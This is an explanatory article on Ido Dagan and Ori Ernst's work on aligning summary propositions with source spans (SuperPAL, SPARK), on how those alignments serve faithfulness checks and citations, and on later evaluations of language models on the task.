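# Ido Dagan and Ori Ernst's work on aligning summary propositions with their sources, and its use for faithfulness

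## What does it mean to align a summary with its sources, and why align propositions?

Summary-source alignment links each piece of a summary to the places in the original documents that convey the same information. To align a digest of five news stories, a person or program goes through it fact by fact and marks the words in the stories that match each fact. Researchers use these links to train programs that write summaries. Readers can also use them to trace a statement to its source, which is useful because text generators often add things that their sources do not contain.

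Ori Ernst and Ido Dagan, of Bar-Ilan University, have worked on the task since 2020 with colleagues, including some from Amazon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2021) treated alignment as a separate problem, with hand-checked test data and a trained aligner named SuperPAL. In 2022 the group built a summarizer that gathers matching statements from several documents and fuses them into sentences. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) added SPARK, a larger collection of alignments with datasets for six related tasks. Ernst worked on SPARK as an intern at Amazon. Most of this work concerns multi-document summarization, writing one summary of several documents on the same topic.

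### Propositions and links

In this line of work, a proposition is one standalone fact, made up of a predicate (usually a verb) and its arguments, the people and things that the predicate relates. Ernst and colleagues (2021) call the span of words that expresses a proposition an "information unit". This span can have gaps. Their example, "The boy went home and ate dinner", contains two propositions that share the boy, and the second, "The boy ... ate dinner", skips the words in the middle.

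An alignment joins a proposition in the summary to a span in a source document. Ernst and colleagues (2024) write the alignments for one summary as a set of pairs,

H = {(s₁, d₁), (s₂, d₂), …, (sₙ, dₙ)},

where each s is a span in the summary and each d is a span in the documents with the same information. The same s can turn up in several pairs, because news stories on one event repeat each other. Every proposition in the summary should turn up at least once. Their instructions to annotators ask for the smallest set of source words that covers the whole summary proposition and brings in nothing else.

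An example from the 2021 paper concerns the Cambodian leader Hun Sen. The summary sentence joins two propositions with the word "while":

1. "A U.S. House resolution criticized Hun Sen's regime"
2. "the opposition tried to cut off his access to loans"

In the matching document sentence, Cambodia's ruling party responded on a Tuesday to "criticisms of its leader in the U.S. Congress" with a lengthy defense of Hun Sen's human rights record. Only the quoted phrase corresponds to anything in the summary sentence, and only to its first proposition.

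If an aligner linked the two whole sentences instead, the opposition's move against the loans would appear to have a source, although the document sentence contains nothing about loans. The party's reply and its defense of the human rights record would also count as content that the summary's author considered important, even though the author left both out.

Even the narrow link is looser than it looks. A person who read only that document sentence would learn that someone in Congress had criticized Hun Sen, but not that the House had passed or even drafted a resolution. The two spans plainly concern the same event. That is enough to align them in the 2021 data, but it doesn't establish that the document span supports the summary's statement.

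### Support, entailment and attribution

A text is faithful when its sources support everything in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) say that a summary contains a hallucination if the input document does not support any one of its spans. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

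A summary can be true without being faithful to its source. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. The journalist's own one-sentence summary gives the year of the election as 2016. That is correct, but the article does not mention the year, so the summary is, strictly speaking, unfaithful.

Attribution means pointing from a piece of generated text to the source passages that support it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison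 was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph, although the hearer has to subtract to get his age. No span in the paragraph gives his age, so an aligner looking for one span with the same information would find nothing to mark.

The test also requires a statement that a hearer can interpret. For Rashkin and colleagues, "He was 25 years old" does not qualify until someone has worked out who "he" is. Spans cut from a summary are often hard to interpret on their own. The second Hun Sen proposition, for example, makes sense only next to the first because it contains "his access to loans". In the 2021 annotation, workers saw each summary proposition in bold inside its full sentence.

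Entailment is the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Dagan had worked on it long before the alignment papers, and the usual definition in language processing goes back to a 2006 paper on which he was first author. According to the *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a text entails a hypothesis when people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. This standard is less strict than logical proof, and it applies in one direction. "The defendant flew from Egypt to Turkey on January 10" entails that the defendant flew to Turkey on January 10, but the second statement doesn't entail the first, since the flight could have left from anywhere.

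The NIST task is a close precursor of the alignment work. Programs received ten newswire documents on one topic and a short statement drawn from human summaries, and had to find every document sentence that entailed the statement. Ernst and colleagues narrowed the target from a sentence to a span and relaxed the entailment requirement. Under the 2024 guidelines, a source span may refer directly to the summary's event or may entail it, as when a summary generalizes over several incidents. The relation is looser still in the 2021 data, as in the House resolution example.

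### The Pyramid method and the direction of comparison

The choice of propositions as the unit comes from the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004 as a way for people to grade machine summaries. Evaluators break several human summaries of the same documents into content units, each no bigger than a clause. A unit gets one point for every human summary that contains it. The evaluators then add up the points for the units that the machine's summary expresses and divide by the highest total possible with the same number of units. For example, if there are four human summaries and two units appear in all of them, a machine summary with one four-point unit and one one-point unit gets 5 of a possible 8 points, for a score of 0.625.

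Nenkova and Passonneau matched units smaller than sentences because a machine-written sentence can contain one fact that the human summaries share and another that they lack. Ernst and colleagues (2021) adopted this reasoning and also used old Pyramid annotations to make SuperPAL's training data.

A Pyramid score measures how much of the wanted content a summary contains, whereas faithfulness is about how much of the summary the sources support. A summary made of one accurate, trivial sentence is faithful but would get a very poor Pyramid score. A summary with every important fact and one invention could score well and still be unfaithful. The score cannot distinguish an invented statement from a true one that no human summarizer thought worth including, because neither earns points. Pyramid evaluators also compare a machine summary with human summaries, while checking faithfulness requires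 comparing it with the source documents.

The difference resembles the one between recall and precision, two measures that recur throughout this literature. Recall is the share of the correct items that a method finds. Precision is the share of the items it proposes that are correct. If 12 true links exist between a summary and its sources, and an aligner proposes 10 links of which 6 are right, its recall is 6/12, or 0.50, and its precision is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

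F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.55 here. These figures grade the aligner. An aligner with high precision proposes few wrong links, and that alone does not make the summary it works on faithful.

Ernst and colleagues align source documents with a reference summary, a human-written summary that comes with a dataset as the model answer. The alignments therefore record what the human author selected. Source propositions linked to the summary count as salient, meaning important enough to include, and the rest do not. This assumes that the reference summary is faithful, which Ernst and colleagues (2024) list among the limitations of their data.

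### Why not match whole sentences?

Before 2020, most researchers who needed alignments matched full sentences by word overlap, usually measured with ROUGE. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced this family of scores for comparing a machine summary with human ones. ROUGE-N is the share of a human summary's n-grams (runs of N consecutive words) that also occur in the machine summary. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two summaries share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

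Lin's own example shows how little ROUGE scores depend on meaning. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both get a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L does better, giving the first 0.75, but it still gives the second 0.5 even though that sentence reverses who killed whom.

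The problem is no smaller in real summaries. For the Goldsmith article, one system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, getting the party, first name and event wrong. Maynez and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100 for that summary, and 66.7 for one that correctly said Zac Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election. Across the summaries they studied, automatic estimates of whether the document entailed the summary correlated better with human judgments of faithfulness than ROUGE did.

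Researchers also used ROUGE to align sentences. For each sentence of a reference summary, a program found the one or two document sentences with the highest ROUGE score and treated them as that sentence's sources. In 2018, Yen-Chun Chen and Mohit Bansal (Bansal later co-authored the alignment papers) used the matched sentences as examples of salient content to train a summarizer to pick sentences like them. In 2019, Logan Lebanoff and colleagues used pairs of document sentences that matched the same summary sentence to train a program to merge two sentences into one.

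Ernst and colleagues (2021) found two faults in this practice. First, researchers scored the final summaries but did not check the alignments themselves, so a bad match could pass into the training data unnoticed, and there was no way to compare alignment methods. Second, sentences that match only in part carry along content that does not match, as in the Hun Sen example.

Several sentence pairs in the paper show how much this extra content lowers the measured similarity. The scores below are ROUGE-L, first for the full sentences and then for only their matching propositions.

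| Subject of the pair | Full sentences | Matching propositions |
|---|---|---|
| A man without medical qualifications who removed another man's hand | 17.85 | 28.57 |
| A lawsuit over a hostile workplace at Magic Leap | 25.00 | 50.00 |
| Ecevit's attempt to form a government | 25.80 | 50.00 |
| Criticism of Hun Sen in Congress | 20.40 | 21.05 |

In the first three rows, the score rises once the surrounding material is removed. In the Hun Sen row it hardly changes, because the two propositions describe the same event in different words. Smaller units do not solve this problem, and an aligner that counts shared words will still make mistakes on such pairs.

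Ernst and colleagues (2021) give an example of each kind of mistake. ROUGE wrongly matched a summary proposition in which the "opposition leaders Ranariddh and Sam Rainsy" wanted something to take place abroad with a document proposition in which the same two men were "citing Hun Sen's threats". The names account for nearly all of the overlap. ROUGE also missed a match about the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group. In the summary, the center's "most outstanding successes" are in "civil lawsuits against hate groups", and in the document it wins "major legal fights against the Ku Klux Klan" and other white supremacist groups. The two share only the words "the", "against" and "groups". SuperPAL, which learned from examples of matching propositions, found the match. It is a good one, though here too the document span falls slightly short of the summary, because it doesn't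 show that these were the center's greatest successes.

Whole sentences bring in a lot of text that doesn't match the summary. On the paper's hand-annotated test topics, only 37 percent of the words in the sentences that the ROUGE method selected belonged to propositions that matched the summary. Using SuperPAL's links to choose the sentences raised the figure to 52 percent, so some of the unmatched text came from choosing the wrong sentences. The nearly half that was still unmatched comes from using whole sentences.

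The gain for summarization was small. Ernst and colleagues (2021) retrained Chen and Bansal's summarizer on sentences chosen using SuperPAL, and its best ROUGE-1 score on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 40.06 to 40.40, with a margin of error of about 0.22 on each. The experiment put the propositions back into full sentences before using them, so it could not test their main advantage. ROUGE also doesn't measure whether the summaries became more faithful.

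Cutting sentences into propositions can introduce errors, because a program has to decide where to cut. The 2021 paper includes a mock summary assembled from automatically extracted propositions. The source sentence is about an Air Force veteran who tried to reach Syria, was turned back before he got to "the war-torn country", and later pleaded not guilty in a federal court. The extractor attached the verb to the nearest noun, so the resulting line begins "The war-torn country entered a not guilty plea".

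## How does SuperPAL find alignments, and how accurate is it?

SuperPAL starts with the same cutting step that produced the veteran's muddled line. An Open Information Extraction program extracts propositions, each made up of a predicate and its arguments, from every sentence in the summary and the source documents. "Open" means that the program works without a fixed list of relations such as "born in" or "works for". SuperPAL then pairs every proposition in the summary with every proposition in the documents. A summary with 15 propositions and three news stories with 100 each produce 4,500 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated.

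A classifier gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and SuperPAL keeps the pairs that score at least 0.5. The classifier consists of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a small added layer that turns RoBERTa's representation of the two texts into the score. Before being trained on alignments, the model was trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. This helps because judging whether one sentence follows from another is similar to judging whether two spans convey the same information.

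The group has released the trained classifier, and the page for biu-nlp's *SuperPAL model* (the name is that of Bar-Ilan's language-processing group) gives a sample input:

- "Prime Minister Hun Sen insisted that talks take place in Cambodia."
- "Cambodian leader Hun Sen rejected opposition parties' demands for talks outside the country."

The two sentences share only the words "Hun", "Sen" and "talks", so a word-overlap score would be low. Neither quite entails the other, because the first leaves out the opposition's demands, and someone who rejects talks abroad might not want talks at home either.

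Unlike the human annotators, the classifier receives the two spans without the surrounding sentences, so it lacks the context to identify who a pronoun refers to.

### Training links from old evaluations

Ernst and colleagues (2021) needed thousands of matched spans to train the classifier, and they got them from old Pyramid evaluations without new manual alignment. Pyramid evaluators had marked the words in human summaries that expressed a content unit, and then the words in machine summaries that expressed the same unit. Many of those machine summaries were extractive, made of sentences copied from the source documents, so any phrase an evaluator marked in them also appears in a source document.

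If a phrase in the human summary and a phrase that the machine copied from an article both match the same content unit, the two phrases should match each other. Pairs that the evaluations did not connect served as negative examples. This produced 23,492 positive pairs and 219,772 negative ones.

In samples that the group checked, 11 percent of the positive labels and 5 percent of the negative labels were wrong. The errors among the negatives matter more because there are so many negatives. If the sampled rates hold for the whole set, about 11,000 of the negatives are real matches, compared with about 21,000 correct positives, so roughly a third of the real matches in the training data are mislabeled. Training on such data could well make a classifier predict too few matches, and SuperPAL does miss many more links than it wrongly predicts.

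### The test data and the overlap rule

For development and testing, the group wanted alignments that people had made directly. Crowdworkers annotated 21 topics, each a set of documents with a summary, in three separate tasks, and experts cleaned up the results. The news topics came from DUC, a series of summarization evaluations that NIST ran in the 2000s, and Multi-News, which pairs sets of news articles with professionally written summaries. Only 11 of the topics were for testing.

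The crowd annotators found 76 percent of the links that an expert found. Such omissions can make an aligner look less accurate than it is, because a correct link that the annotators overlooked counts as a false one.

An aligner will seldom pick exactly the words that a person marked, so the evaluation needs a rule for near misses. Ernst and colleagues (2021) used the Jaccard index, the number of words that two spans share divided by the number of words in either of them:

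J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of word positions in the aligner's span, and B is the set in the annotator's. Identical spans score 1, and spans with no word in common score 0. The threshold for a match is low, at 0.25.

Suppose an annotator marks ten words in an invented article, "the court cleared the minister of taking bribes in 2009". An extraction program could easily extract "the minister … taking bribes", since "taking" is a predicate with its own arguments. All four words are in the annotator's span, so the intersection is 4, the union is 10 and J is 0.4. That is well above the threshold, even though the extracted span omits the verdict and reads like an accusation.

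Overlong spans can also pass. If an aligner returned a 30-word sentence that contained the ten marked words, J would be 10/30, or 0.33. The rule is a reasonable test of whether an aligner finds the right part of the text, but it gives little credit for leaving out the surrounding words, which was the main reason for working with propositions.

### Results on the 2021 test set

Under this rule, SuperPAL reached an F1 of 52.5, compared with 35.9 for an ensemble of several ready-made similarity measures and 29.4 for ROUGE alone. Supervised training therefore made a large difference, even with such noisy labels.

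SuperPAL's precision was 65.9 and its recall 43.6. This corresponds to about 66 proposed links for every 100 the annotators marked, with 44 right, 22 wrong, and 56 of the annotators' links missed. Coverage, which measures how much of the summary gets linked to the sources, was higher than recall at 54.4. The two can differ because news stories repeat each other. If the sources mention a fact three times and an aligner finds only one mention, the fact counts as covered but two links are missed.

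SuperPAL misses some links because the extraction program never proposes a span close enough to the one a person marked, so the classifier has no pair to score. Ernst and colleagues (2021) found that this limits recall to roughly 90 percent, even with a perfect classifier. SuperPAL missed 56 of every 100 links, about 10 because of the extraction step and the other 46 because the classifier either scored the right pair below the cut-off or selected a different one.

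The group also tested SuperPAL on the coarser task of identifying salient sentences. A document sentence counts as salient if some part of it matches the summary. SuperPAL's F1 was 61.8, against about 49 for the ROUGE approach. But the summarizer trained on SuperPAL's sentences improved by only about a third of a ROUGE point.

### Checks against later human annotation

Chance could strongly affect results on a test set of only 11 topics, but two later projects from Dagan's group provide larger test sets. In the first, *Controlled Text Reduction*, Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) set a different task, in which a program takes a document with highlighted passages and writes a short text containing all of the highlighted content and nothing else. To get test data, they gave 11 trained crowdworkers 488 pairs, each made up of one news document and its summary, and had them highlight the document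 phrases behind each fact in the summary. They then ran SuperPAL on the same pairs and compared its highlights with the workers', counting only content words.

Precision was 66.17, recall 68.35 and F1 65.24. F1 is lower than both precision and recall because all three scores are averaged over the pairs. Recall is much better here than in 2021, but the test is also easier. It compares all the highlights for a summary at once, so a phrase that SuperPAL linked to the wrong fact still counts as correct if it belongs to another fact in the summary. A single document also has fewer repeated mentions to find.

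The workers agreed with each other much more than SuperPAL agreed with them. Slobodkin and colleagues measured an average Jaccard index of 82.09 between the workers' highlights on three pairs that all 11 workers annotated. Jaccard is a harsher measure than F1, so an F1 of 65 on a single comparison corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 48. The conversion is only rough for averages, and the workers' figure compares highlights one summary sentence at a time, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain.

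The researchers concluded that SuperPAL was good enough to produce training data but not test data. They used it to highlight another 1,911 DUC pairs and 285,073 pairs from CNN and the Daily Mail, and trained a text generator on the result. In a manual check of ten documents, about 52 percent of the facts in the generator's output came from the highlighted passages, compared with 30 percent without highlights. The highlights clearly influenced the generator, but nearly half of its facts still came from elsewhere, and the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy training highlights from the generator's own limits.

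The second project, SPARK, includes 100 Multi-News topics that trained annotators aligned by hand. Ernst and colleagues (2024) used SuperPAL on these topics for a task they call evidence detection, which means finding every span in the documents that conveys a given summary proposition. The test has 1,332 propositions, with an average of 1.7 matching spans each. SuperPAL's word-level F1 was 0.36. Linking a span to the wrong fact now lowers the score, as do extra or missing words, which the Jaccard rule mostly allowed. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to what someone checking a particular statement would need.

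OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did worse on the same task, scoring 0.22 with instructions alone and 0.32 with one worked example. But it did better on a related task, which was to take a list of spans and group those that state the same fact. There it scored 0.71, or 0.83 with an example, while a clustering method based on SuperPAL's scores got 0.33. These grouping scores are V-measures, which are higher when each group contains only one fact and all the spans stating that fact are in the same group. Ernst and colleagues attribute the difference to input length, since grouping does not require reading whole documents. So by 2024 a general-purpose model was already better than SuperPAL at recognizing that two short texts matched, but it was weak at searching several articles for them.

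SuperPAL also produced SPARK's training data, about 1.5 million links for 44,500 topics. That is about 34 links per topic, whereas the human annotators averaged 23 on their 100 topics. Both sets have almost the same number of distinct facts per topic (14.1 and 13.6), so SuperPAL attached more document spans to each fact. Some of the extra links may come from overlapping spans that the extraction program cut from the same sentence, and some are probably wrong. Both sets are news, and the researchers expect SuperPAL to be less accurate on other kinds of text because it was trained on news.

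### Where the task stands in 2026

SuperPAL's scores are now of historical interest, but the human alignments from 2021 have outlasted the model. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), on summaries with references to their sources, uses them as its answer key for locating the exact source passage.

Current language models are good at matching summary sentences to whole chapters, a coarser kind of alignment. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave a model the numbered sentences of a novel's Wikipedia plot summary and one chapter at a time, and asked which sentences described that chapter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 88 against 172 matches that two experts had made in four novels, compared with 83 for GPT-5.2 and 22 for a word-overlap baseline. However, a model can find the right chapter without identifying the words that support the sentence.

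The closest recent test to SuperPAL's task is PROPALIGN, from Georgetown University. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) split documents into numbered discourse units, which are roughly clauses. They gave a language model a document with one of its summaries and asked it to list the units that contributed something to the summary. The test set has 32 documents, with 3,779 units in total. Each document has five human summaries, so there are nearly 19,000 pairs of a unit and a summary. The table gives F1 over those pairs for prompts with instructions alone and for prompts with one worked example from the same genre.

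| | Instructions only | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.601 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.515 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 0.431 | 0.496 |

Combining Claude's and GPT's answers with hand-made linguistic annotations raised F1 to 0.622, but that method can't run on new text, which has no such annotations. The human score was 0.703.

The eight-point difference between 0.60 on PROPALIGN and SuperPAL's 52.5 doesn't measure five years of progress, because the tests differ. PROPALIGN supplied the units to be aligned, so the models didn't have to extract them and extraction errors couldn't limit their scores. But its documents cover 16 genres, including court transcripts, podcasts and casual conversation, where a summary seldom repeats the wording of its source. Its reference alignments also include looser links than those in the 2021 data.

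The 0.60 score also doesn't show the most that models can do. Ai and colleagues chose two of the three models partly for their price and switched off step-by-step reasoning to save money; access to the models cost $35 in total. The human score is an imperfect comparison because it measures how well two annotators agreed on half of the test set before their disagreements were settled, whereas the models had to match the settled answers.

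Claude Sonnet 5 with an example scores 0.709, matching the human figure, when it is judged only on whether a unit appears in at least one of the five summaries. Pooling the summaries this way hides links to the wrong place, as it does for the highlights in *Controlled Text Reduction*.

Several of the models' errors come from treating a related topic as a match. One summary describes money as a form of debt whose value depends on how much of it is in circulation. The GPT model linked this to "You can borrow from your own people", which is about debt but not that claim. In a conversation during a board game, the annotators linked the summary's mention of cards to "How many cards do you have?", but Claude chose "So you can't have a set", which refers to the cards only indirectly.

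The models were even worse at classifying the links. PROPALIGN separates full matches from two weaker kinds. An "approximate" unit prompted something in the summary without stating it exactly, and a "component" is one of several details that the summary covers with a general statement. When the models also had to identify the type of link, their F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.43. The type can matter as much as the location when someone is checking whether a source supports a statement.

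People find these distinctions hard as well. In the pilot study for the test set, reported in *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026), two annotators gave the same label to 93 percent of the units. That figure is inflated because they judged each unit against one summary at a time, and could easily agree on the roughly 90 percent of units absent from any given summary. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 65 out of 100. It rose to 84 when the researchers ignored the weaker kinds of link and let annotators choose freely among units that repeat the same information.

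The pilot also supports using small units. About a fifth of the sentences in the documents contributed to a summary, and half of those contributed only in part. But small units also create new disagreements between annotators. One summary mentions a family, while the document only lists its members and describes the mother twice, as "my mother twisting her hands" and as "my father's wife with red eyes". One annotator chose the first phrase because it comes earlier in the text, and the other chose the second because the summary doesn't mention twisting.

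## How do alignments help readers trace a statement to its source?

A reader who doubts a statement in a summary wants to see the few words in the sources that bear on it, without rereading every article. Human alignments record where those words are, so researchers can use the alignments to test programs that search for the words. Ernst and colleagues (2024) published SPARK, a collection with 2,256 human alignments.

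Five trained crowdworkers made the human alignments, with one worker assigned to each topic. To measure agreement, the researchers had all five annotate the same 31 summary sentences. The average Jaccard index between two workers, based only on content words, was 0.717. This is good agreement, but the comparison pools all the facts in a sentence.

An aligned source span doesn't always support the summary's statement, because under the guidelines, workers could link two spans if either one entailed the other. For example, "John ate an apple" and "John ate fruit" count as aligned whichever of them is in the source. If the source mentions only fruit, it doesn't support a summary's statement that John ate an apple.

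### Six tasks from one summary

All six of SPARK's tasks come from the same links. The table shows each task's input and required output, with examples from one topic. That topic consists of three articles, from Us Weekly, Entertainment Tonight and Variety, reporting that the band Maroon 5 would play the halftime show at the 2019 Super Bowl.

| Task | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Salience detection | The three articles | Every span that the summary used, such as the news of the band's offer, but not the passage about Justin Timberlake's show a year earlier |
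| Proposition clustering | A list of those spans | Groups of spans that state the same fact, such as "Super Bowl LIII hits Atlanta on February 3" and "on Feb 3rd in Atlanta, Georgia" |
| Evidence detection | The articles and one statement from the summary | Every span in the articles that matches the statement |
| Planning | The groups of spans | An order for the groups and a division into sentences (here the date and place come last) |
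| Sentence fusion | The spans behind one summary sentence | That sentence |
| In-context fusion | The articles with all the spans marked | The whole summary |

An ordinary test of a summarizer scores only the finished text. If the date of the game is missing, the program may have overlooked it in the articles or dropped it while writing, and the score won't show which. In SPARK, each task starts from the human answer to the earlier steps, so a program's poor choice of content cannot lower its score for writing.

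In the first results on salience detection, a model trained on SuperPAL's links reached an F1 of 0.49, while gpt-3.5-turbo got no higher than 0.31. On in-context fusion, where the content was already marked, the trained model and GPT-3.5 had almost equal ROUGE-1 scores, 40.5 and 40.0. So GPT-3.5 had much more trouble choosing the same content as the human author than putting it into words. Its choices weren't necessarily bad, since any content the author left out counts as a mistake.

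The Maroon 5 topic shows how alignments could help a doubtful reader with evidence detection. The summary opens by reporting that "two sources" had told Variety the band had the job. All three articles contain matching spans, but Variety's article cites "multiple sources", while Entertainment Tonight's cites exactly two. The summary's author may have mixed up the two reports, and a reader with the spans side by side could quickly spot this. The alignment doesn't mark the discrepancy, because the annotators only had to find matching passages.

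GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, often added or dropped a word when it copied a passage for this task. The researchers replaced these inexact copies with the closest span from the extraction program, which helped the model's scores.

The alignments also indicate roughly how many passages a reader needs. Of the 1,332 statements in the test, 577 have only one matching span. On average, the best single span contains 51.8 percent of the words in a statement, and all the matching spans together contain 54.2 percent. Shared words are a rough guide to support, but one well-chosen passage usually seems to give the reader most of the support found in the sources.

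### Choosing the sources before writing

An aligner searches for sources after someone has written the summary. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model copies out the source spans that it is going to use.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each future sentence, and puts the groups in order.
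3. It writes the text one sentence at a time, each from its own group.

In the last step, the model looks for the next sentence that maximizes

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁),

where s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences it has already written and Cᵢ₊₁ is the group of spans for the next one. That group then serves as the sentence's citation, so nobody has to search for one. The earlier sentences are there for the sake of flow. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30 percent fitted the text better when the model could see what came before, mostly because it used pronouns and other references more naturally.

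The researchers also tried the usual order, in which a program looks for supporting passages after the summary is written. This produced citations nearly twice as long, at 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence compared with 75. According to an automatic entailment test, the citations supported 67.8 percent of the sentences, compared with 72.8 percent. The difference was much larger for answers to questions, at 50.2 percent compared with 89.3 percent.

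Alignments supply training data for all three steps. A model can learn which spans to select from the aligned source spans, how to group them from the summary sentences they align with, and what to write from the text of those sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues trained summarization models on automatic alignments that the group had produced for its 2022 summarizer, and used SPARK's human alignments for development and testing. The trained models did worse than Google's Gemini given instructions and a few examples. On the same entailment test, the best trained version scored 64.4 percent and the best Gemini version scored 79.5 percent.

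Much of that gap came from how the trained models cut their spans. When the researchers replaced each span with the full sentence around it, the trained version's score rose from 64.4 to 80.1 percent, while Gemini's rose only from 79.5 to 80.6. The trained models had apparently found the right sentences but cited fragments too short to stand on their own.

For the human tests, the researchers used a Gemini version that planned and wrote in a single pass, so the tests are evidence for selecting sources first, not for training on alignments. They compared this version with ALCE, a 2023 method by Tianyu Gao and colleagues in which a language model adds bracketed numbers as it writes, each pointing to a whole document.

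| | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |

Checking became 53 percent faster for summaries and 41 percent faster for answers. The paper describes the citations as 45 times shorter on average, but that figure fits only the answers, where the average length fell from 2,153 tokens to 48. For summaries it fell from 844 to 75, which is about 11 times shorter.

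The support figures are less certain than the times. When three people each judged a sample of sentences, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.37 out of 1, so differences of seven to nine points could shift with other judges. Still, it makes sense that summaries would lose some support, because a few highlighted phrases can easily leave out something a sentence needs, while the whole article contains nearly all of it.

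The researchers looked at 109 sentences that the judges had marked as unsupported. About 42 percent had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence as the highlight or the one next to it, where a reader can find it quickly. For example, one summary sentence refers to "Obama's campaign finance report", but the highlighted passage has only "The president's campaign finance report". The model can pick up such details because it sees each highlight inside its article. The rest of the sentences did not have even partial support from their highlights, and for those the reader may have to go back to the whole article.

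Checking was faster, but selecting the spans and writing a summary took about 50 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for ALCE.

### Letting the reader pick the statement

Attribute First provides a citation for each sentence, but a reader may doubt only one detail in that sentence. In *LAQuer* (2025), short for "Localized Attribution Queries", Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues proposed letting readers highlight any phrase in a generated text and get the source spans for that phrase alone.

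Like the spans in the alignment data, a highlighted phrase often depends on the text around it. In the paper's example, "They deserve to know what they are eating", "They" refers to consumers, who are mentioned in the previous sentence. LAQuer therefore first rewrites the phrase as a statement that makes sense on its own, a step called decontextualization. GPT-4o then copies out the source passages that support the rewritten statement.

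Hirsch and colleagues used SPARK's human alignments to estimate how much text a reader would have to read if the links were perfect. The table gives the average number of characters.

| What the reader checks | Matching spans | Full source sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 128 | 279 | 4,680 |
| One summary sentence | 231 | 485 | 7,227 |

When citations are exact spans, checking a single fact instead of a whole sentence cuts the reading by about 45 percent. The paper's text gives the reduction as 54 percent, but it compares 128 characters with the figure for full source sentences. Most of the reduction in reading comes from citing full sentences instead of whole documents, which removes about 4,400 characters per fact. Citing exact spans instead of full sentences removes only another 150, or a line or two of print.

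Actual performance was far from this ideal. When the researchers checked by hand, the full source documents supported 91.5 percent of the decontextualized facts in the summaries, but the passages GPT-4o picked out supported only 39.0 percent. For answers to questions, the figures were 90.9 and 59.5 percent. The check covered only 20 examples per task and method, but the gap for summaries is too large to be due to sampling chance.

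Many of the failures happened because the selected passages lacked context. In a text about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the highlighted phrase "his views on presidential power" is decontextualized, or rewritten to stand alone, as a statement about Kavanaugh's views. A passage that supports the rest of the statement but doesn't name him fails the test. In another case, GPT-4o found passages about the "contentious issues" in the statement but left out the part that identified the Supreme Court. On an automatic test, the selected passages supported 62.5 percent of the summary facts as originally worded and 49.7 percent after decontextualization.

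The 39 percent figure may therefore understate how useful the links are to someone who sees the highlight inside an article that is obviously about Kavanaugh. The experiment had no real readers, so it can't show whether this is true. GPT-4o split the texts into facts, an average of 2.6 per sentence, and the researchers treated the corresponding words as if a reader had highlighted them. They did not measure how long checking took.

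The problem is worse when the citations are already short. Attribute First's own citations supported 54.3 percent of the decontextualized summary facts, and narrowing them further with GPT-4o reduced this to 31.6 percent. If the highlighted spans leave out the name or topic, a program that searches only those spans cannot recover it.

### How short should a citation be?

The same trade-off appears when models cite source chunks of different sizes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four language models long documents divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. The models answered questions and cited the chunks that supported each statement. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only statements that cited about the same total amount of text.

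The smallest chunks never gave the best citations. The best size was usually four or eight sentences, and using it raised citation quality by a median of 40 percent over the smallest size, with little change in how many answers were correct. In one example, a model working with single sentences cited the one that names Alberic III but not the nearby sentences explaining the relationship in question, whereas larger chunks included both.

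Part of this gain may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues count a cited chunk as relevant if any part of it is relevant. If a model cites four sentences and only one is relevant, the precision is 1/4 when each sentence is a separate chunk, but 1 when all four form a single chunk. A person would have to read the same four sentences either way. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the shortest citation is the best one.

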